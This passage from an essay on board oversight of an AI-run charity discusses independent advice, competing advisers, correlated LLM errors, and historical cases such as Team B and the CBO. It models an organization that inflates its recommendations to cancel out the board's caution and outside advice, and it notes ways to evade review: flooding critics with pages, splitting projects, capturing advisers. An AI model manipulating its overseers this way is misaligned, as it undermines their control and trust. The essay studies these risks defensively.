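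Opposed advisers may also work harder. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe a model by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole in which a principal can't see how much effort her advisers put into research. In the model, two advocates with opposite interests either find more information than a single neutral adviser would or cost the principal less for what they find. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye found that two competing persuaders who reported in turn revealed more in total than a single persuader did.

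However, Gentzkow and Kamenica's model assumes that nobody can drown out a rival with useless messages. An AI-run charity could answer a ten-page outside report with 300 pages the same day, so the board should limit the length of replies.

### An organization that expects the second opinion

An organization that can predict an outsider's advice can adjust its own to cancel the outsider's influence. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models a decision maker who hears from an adviser and may also consult a personal AI. The adviser can predict the AI's answer, for instance by asking it the same question.

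Suppose the board starts from 40 million, an outside source also recommends 40 million, and the organization's target is 80 million. Without the outside source, the board averages its own figure with the organization's. When it consults the source, it gives that advice as much weight as the other two figures together, a relative trust of 1.

| How often the board consults the outside source | Organization recommends | Board's figure without it | Board's figure with it | Organization's typical miss |
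|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 120 | 80 | | 0 |
| Half the time | 136 | 88 | 64 | 13 |
| Always | 200 | | 80 | 0 |

If the board never consults the source, the organization only has to offset the board's own caution, so it recommends 120. If the board always consults it, the organization recommends 200 and still gets 80. A source gives no protection if the board always consults it and the organization can fully predict it.

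The organization misses its target only when it doesn't know whether the board will consult the source, because one recommendation has to serve both cases. If *p* is the chance of consultation, *t* the relative trust, *r* the target and *S* the outside advice, its expected squared miss is

*p*(1 − *p*)*t*²(*r* − *S*)² / [(1 − *p*)(1 + *t*)² + *p*].

With *p* = 0.5 and *t* = 1, this is a tenth of 40², or 160, whose square root is about 13. But the misses fall on both sides of the target, and the board still spends an average of 76 million over the two cases.

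Outside advice that the organization can't predict helps more, but only if it carries information. Suppose the board always consults a source that is equally likely to say 20 or 60. The organization recommends 200 as before, and the board spends 70 or 90. If the source's answer is random, the board gains nothing from spending 10 below or above 80. If the source says 60 when nurses are plentiful and 20 when they are scarce, the board spends more when nurses are plentiful, a fact the organization had kept out of its papers.

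Liu and Sinchaisri assume that the decision maker treats each recommendation as an honest but imprecise estimate. A real board would probably question a recommendation of 200 from an organization that recommended 120 last year. Their model can also include a penalty for departing from a standard recommendation, which pulls the advice back towards it. The board can increase that penalty by holding the organization to its past forecasts, or by asking it to submit its figure before it learns that anyone else will advise the board.

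They also ran a forecasting experiment in which 69 university students played city managers. When participants saw both advice labelled as from an official AI system and advice labelled as from a personal one, they gave 35% of the weight in their final forecasts to their own first forecast, 37% to the official system and 28% to the personal one.

In some rounds, the official advice erred by exactly as much as the personal advice, but in the opposite direction. The average error was 24.9 points in those rounds and 30.3 with unadjusted advice, but the difference could easily be due to chance. These rounds tested whether counteracting the personal advice would improve accuracy. Nobody tried to steer participants towards a false target, and the researchers had written all the advice beforehand.

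The findings on access may matter more to a board. Participants sometimes had to type a code within seconds to see the personal AI's advice. They obtained the advice in 51% of rounds with four-character codes and 25% of rounds with ten-character codes. The tasks changed along with the codes, so the codes may not explain the whole drop. Of the 69 participants, 20 did not obtain the advice in any of these rounds. An organization might be able to limit the use of outside advice without forbidding it, by making it slightly awkward to get.

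### Is a second AI system independent?

A board might ask another company's model to check its briefings, but that model might make the same mistakes.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical patterns. The paper cites a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Averaging the forecasts of three equally accurate advisers reduces the typical error by only about 8% if their errors have a correlation of 0.77, compared with about 32% if the correlation is 0.2. At 0.77, even an unlimited number of advisers would reduce it by only 12%.

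Part of that correlation may come from unforeseeable events, which make all forecasters wrong together. The comparison is also rough because the human range comes from earlier research.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem with factual questions that have known answers. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would often choose the same ones too.

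Using models from different vendors reduced shared errors only a little. On the first leaderboard, after adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies. More accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different developers, so newer and better models may be no more independent of each other than these were. Kim and colleagues also found that a model judging others' answers overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks shared mistakes as correct.

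The charity's organization could also run its draft paper through any publicly available model to see what objections it produces. A second AI system is more useful if it has different information. The board may learn more from a model that reads nurses' payslips and patients' letters directly than from a better model that reads only the board paper. People outside the organization would have to collect those documents and sometimes visit to check them.

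### Outsiders in government

Governments have tried several ways to give leaders advice from more than one side. George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, proposed that an American president manage disagreement among officials rather than leave it to bureaucratic infighting. The president would make sure every interesting option had an advocate, make up for differences in the advocates' resources, and watch for signs that the process was failing.

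Equal resources are hard to achieve in an AI-run charity, where one side can produce a costed plan in minutes and the other may be a retired nurse working from a spreadsheet. The manager of the debate also has to stay neutral. Moens (1990), in *Foreign Policy Under Carter*, studied four decisions and concluded that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, changed from a broker into an advocate. *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002), a review of the research, found that practices of this kind had helped uncover avoidable errors, but that governments had applied them too unevenly to evaluate them firmly.

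Outsiders can also bring their own errors. In 1976, CIA director George H. W. Bush let a panel known as Team B write a rival estimate of Soviet strategic forces and aims. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* traces the exercise to a presidential advisory board that believed the official estimates were too low. Team B's members were hard-liners, as Pulcini notes in *Breaking the ONE*. They concluded that the official estimates had understated the threat.

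The Senate committee didn't judge who was right. The historian Raymond Garthoff later concluded that virtually all of Team B's criticisms proved wrong, as quoted in Wikipedia's article on Team B. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) defends Team B, arguing that American analysts still make some of the mistakes the team identified, such as viewing each weapons programme in isolation.

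Team B's members didn't work for the CIA, but according to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *Team B*, they assessed the same classified data. The exercise therefore tested the agency's interpretation more than its facts. It also began with people who thought they knew which way the estimates were wrong. If the charity's board suspects that its organization is too cautious and hires a panel of growth enthusiasts, the panel will probably recommend growth.

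Budget offices have a more lasting form of independence. The US Congress created the Congressional Budget Office in 1974, during a struggle with President Nixon over spending, so that legislators would no longer depend on the White House for figures. Congress appoints the office's director, and the law lets the office request data from government agencies. In 1994 the office estimated that President Clinton's health plan would add about $70 billion to deficits over six years, whereas the administration had forecast savings of nearly $60 billion. Legislators who supported the plan could still vote for it, but they now had a second estimate of its cost.

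Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility depends on the government for many of the costings it checks, which departments and tax officials prepare. Leaders can also ignore such an office. In September 2022, the British government announced large tax cuts without publishing a forecast from the office, which had offered to prepare one. An AI-run charity's rules could prevent this by requiring an outside report before the board votes on any large budget.

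Ministers' personal advisers have excellent access, but they are usually independent only of the department, not of the minister. In Britain, special advisers lose their jobs when their minister leaves, so they have a strong reason to please her and little reason to please officials. They can tell her that officials have left out an option, but they usually need those officials to estimate what it would cost. They may also depend on someone above the minister. In 2020 Sajid Javid resigned as chancellor when the prime minister made him choose between his job and his advisers.

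### Playing the critic and being one

A board without outsiders could appoint one member to argue against each proposal. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared such a devil's advocate with a sincere dissenter in a 2001 experiment. People produced more and better solutions with the sincere dissenter than with any of three versions of the devil's advocate. Listeners may discount an objection when they know the speaker has to make it, and an appointed critic can stop when the meeting gets uncomfortable.

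Assigned criticism can still be better than none. A 1990 review by Charles Schwenk found that it generally led to better decisions than relying on a single expert's plan. The charity's board could tell an AI system to criticize every proposal, but the system would be playing a role and might miss the same problems as the planner. A member who really thinks 80 million is reckless will look for the missing nurses without being told to.

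### When advice becomes a signature

Independent advice doesn't always defeat a claim of undue influence. In *Inche Noriah v Shaik Allie bin Omar* (1929), an elderly woman in Singapore who couldn't read gave property to the nephew who managed her affairs. An honest and independent lawyer explained the document to her, but he didn't know that she was giving away almost everything she owned, and he didn't tell her that she could leave it to her nephew in her will instead. The Privy Council, the final court of appeal for British colonies, cancelled the gift. The lawyer had failed to protect her because he had too little information.

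The advice can also become a formality. After *Etridge*, a British bank can normally protect itself by getting a solicitor's written confirmation that he has advised the wife in a meeting without her husband. A solicitor who sees no conflict of interest may also act for the husband. If the solicitor's advice is poor, the wife normally has a claim against him, but the bank keeps its right to her home. The bank therefore needs the confirmation but has less reason to care whether the advice was good.

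A rule that the charity's board must "receive independent advice" could also become a formality. The organization could choose a convenient firm, send it a summary, and attach the firm's one-page letter to the board's papers. An auditor should ask what the advisers examined for themselves, which facts they couldn't obtain, and how often the board has changed a plan because of them. If they have reviewed 40 plans without objecting to any, either the plans were very good or the reviews were weak. The board could test the reviews by including a plan with a known flaw in the next batch without telling the advisers.

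### Delay, new biases and capture

Outside advice takes time and money, so the board can't seek it on every decision. Suppose a review costs half a million and has a one in ten chance of preventing a mistake. It is worth buying if the mistake would cost more than 5 million, which justifies reviewing the expansion budget but not the purchase of a van. The board should also review a few small decisions at random, because otherwise the organization could avoid review by splitting a large project into small pieces. Delay can do more harm than the fees, particularly in an epidemic, when patients can't wait for the board to get advice. In such cases, the board could approve a first stage and hold back the rest of the money until the advice arrives.

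Advisers have blind spots too, and a board that replaces the organization's view with an outsider's has only changed who influences it. Independent advice is most useful when it gives board members facts and workable plans they lacked and leaves the choice to them.

The organization may also win the adviser over. An adviser who visits every month, relies on the organization's staff systems and hopes for another contract has much the same reasons to adopt its view as a minister has to adopt a department's. Appointing advisers for a single fixed term would limit this effect but leave them less experienced, as rotation does for ministers.

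When choosing an adviser, a board that already wants 80 million may prefer candidates who find that figure reasonable, even if the organization has no say in the appointment. The charity's donors or a regulator could appoint the adviser instead, for a fixed term and a fee that doesn't depend on the advice. The board could still reject the advice, but it couldn't dismiss the adviser for giving it.
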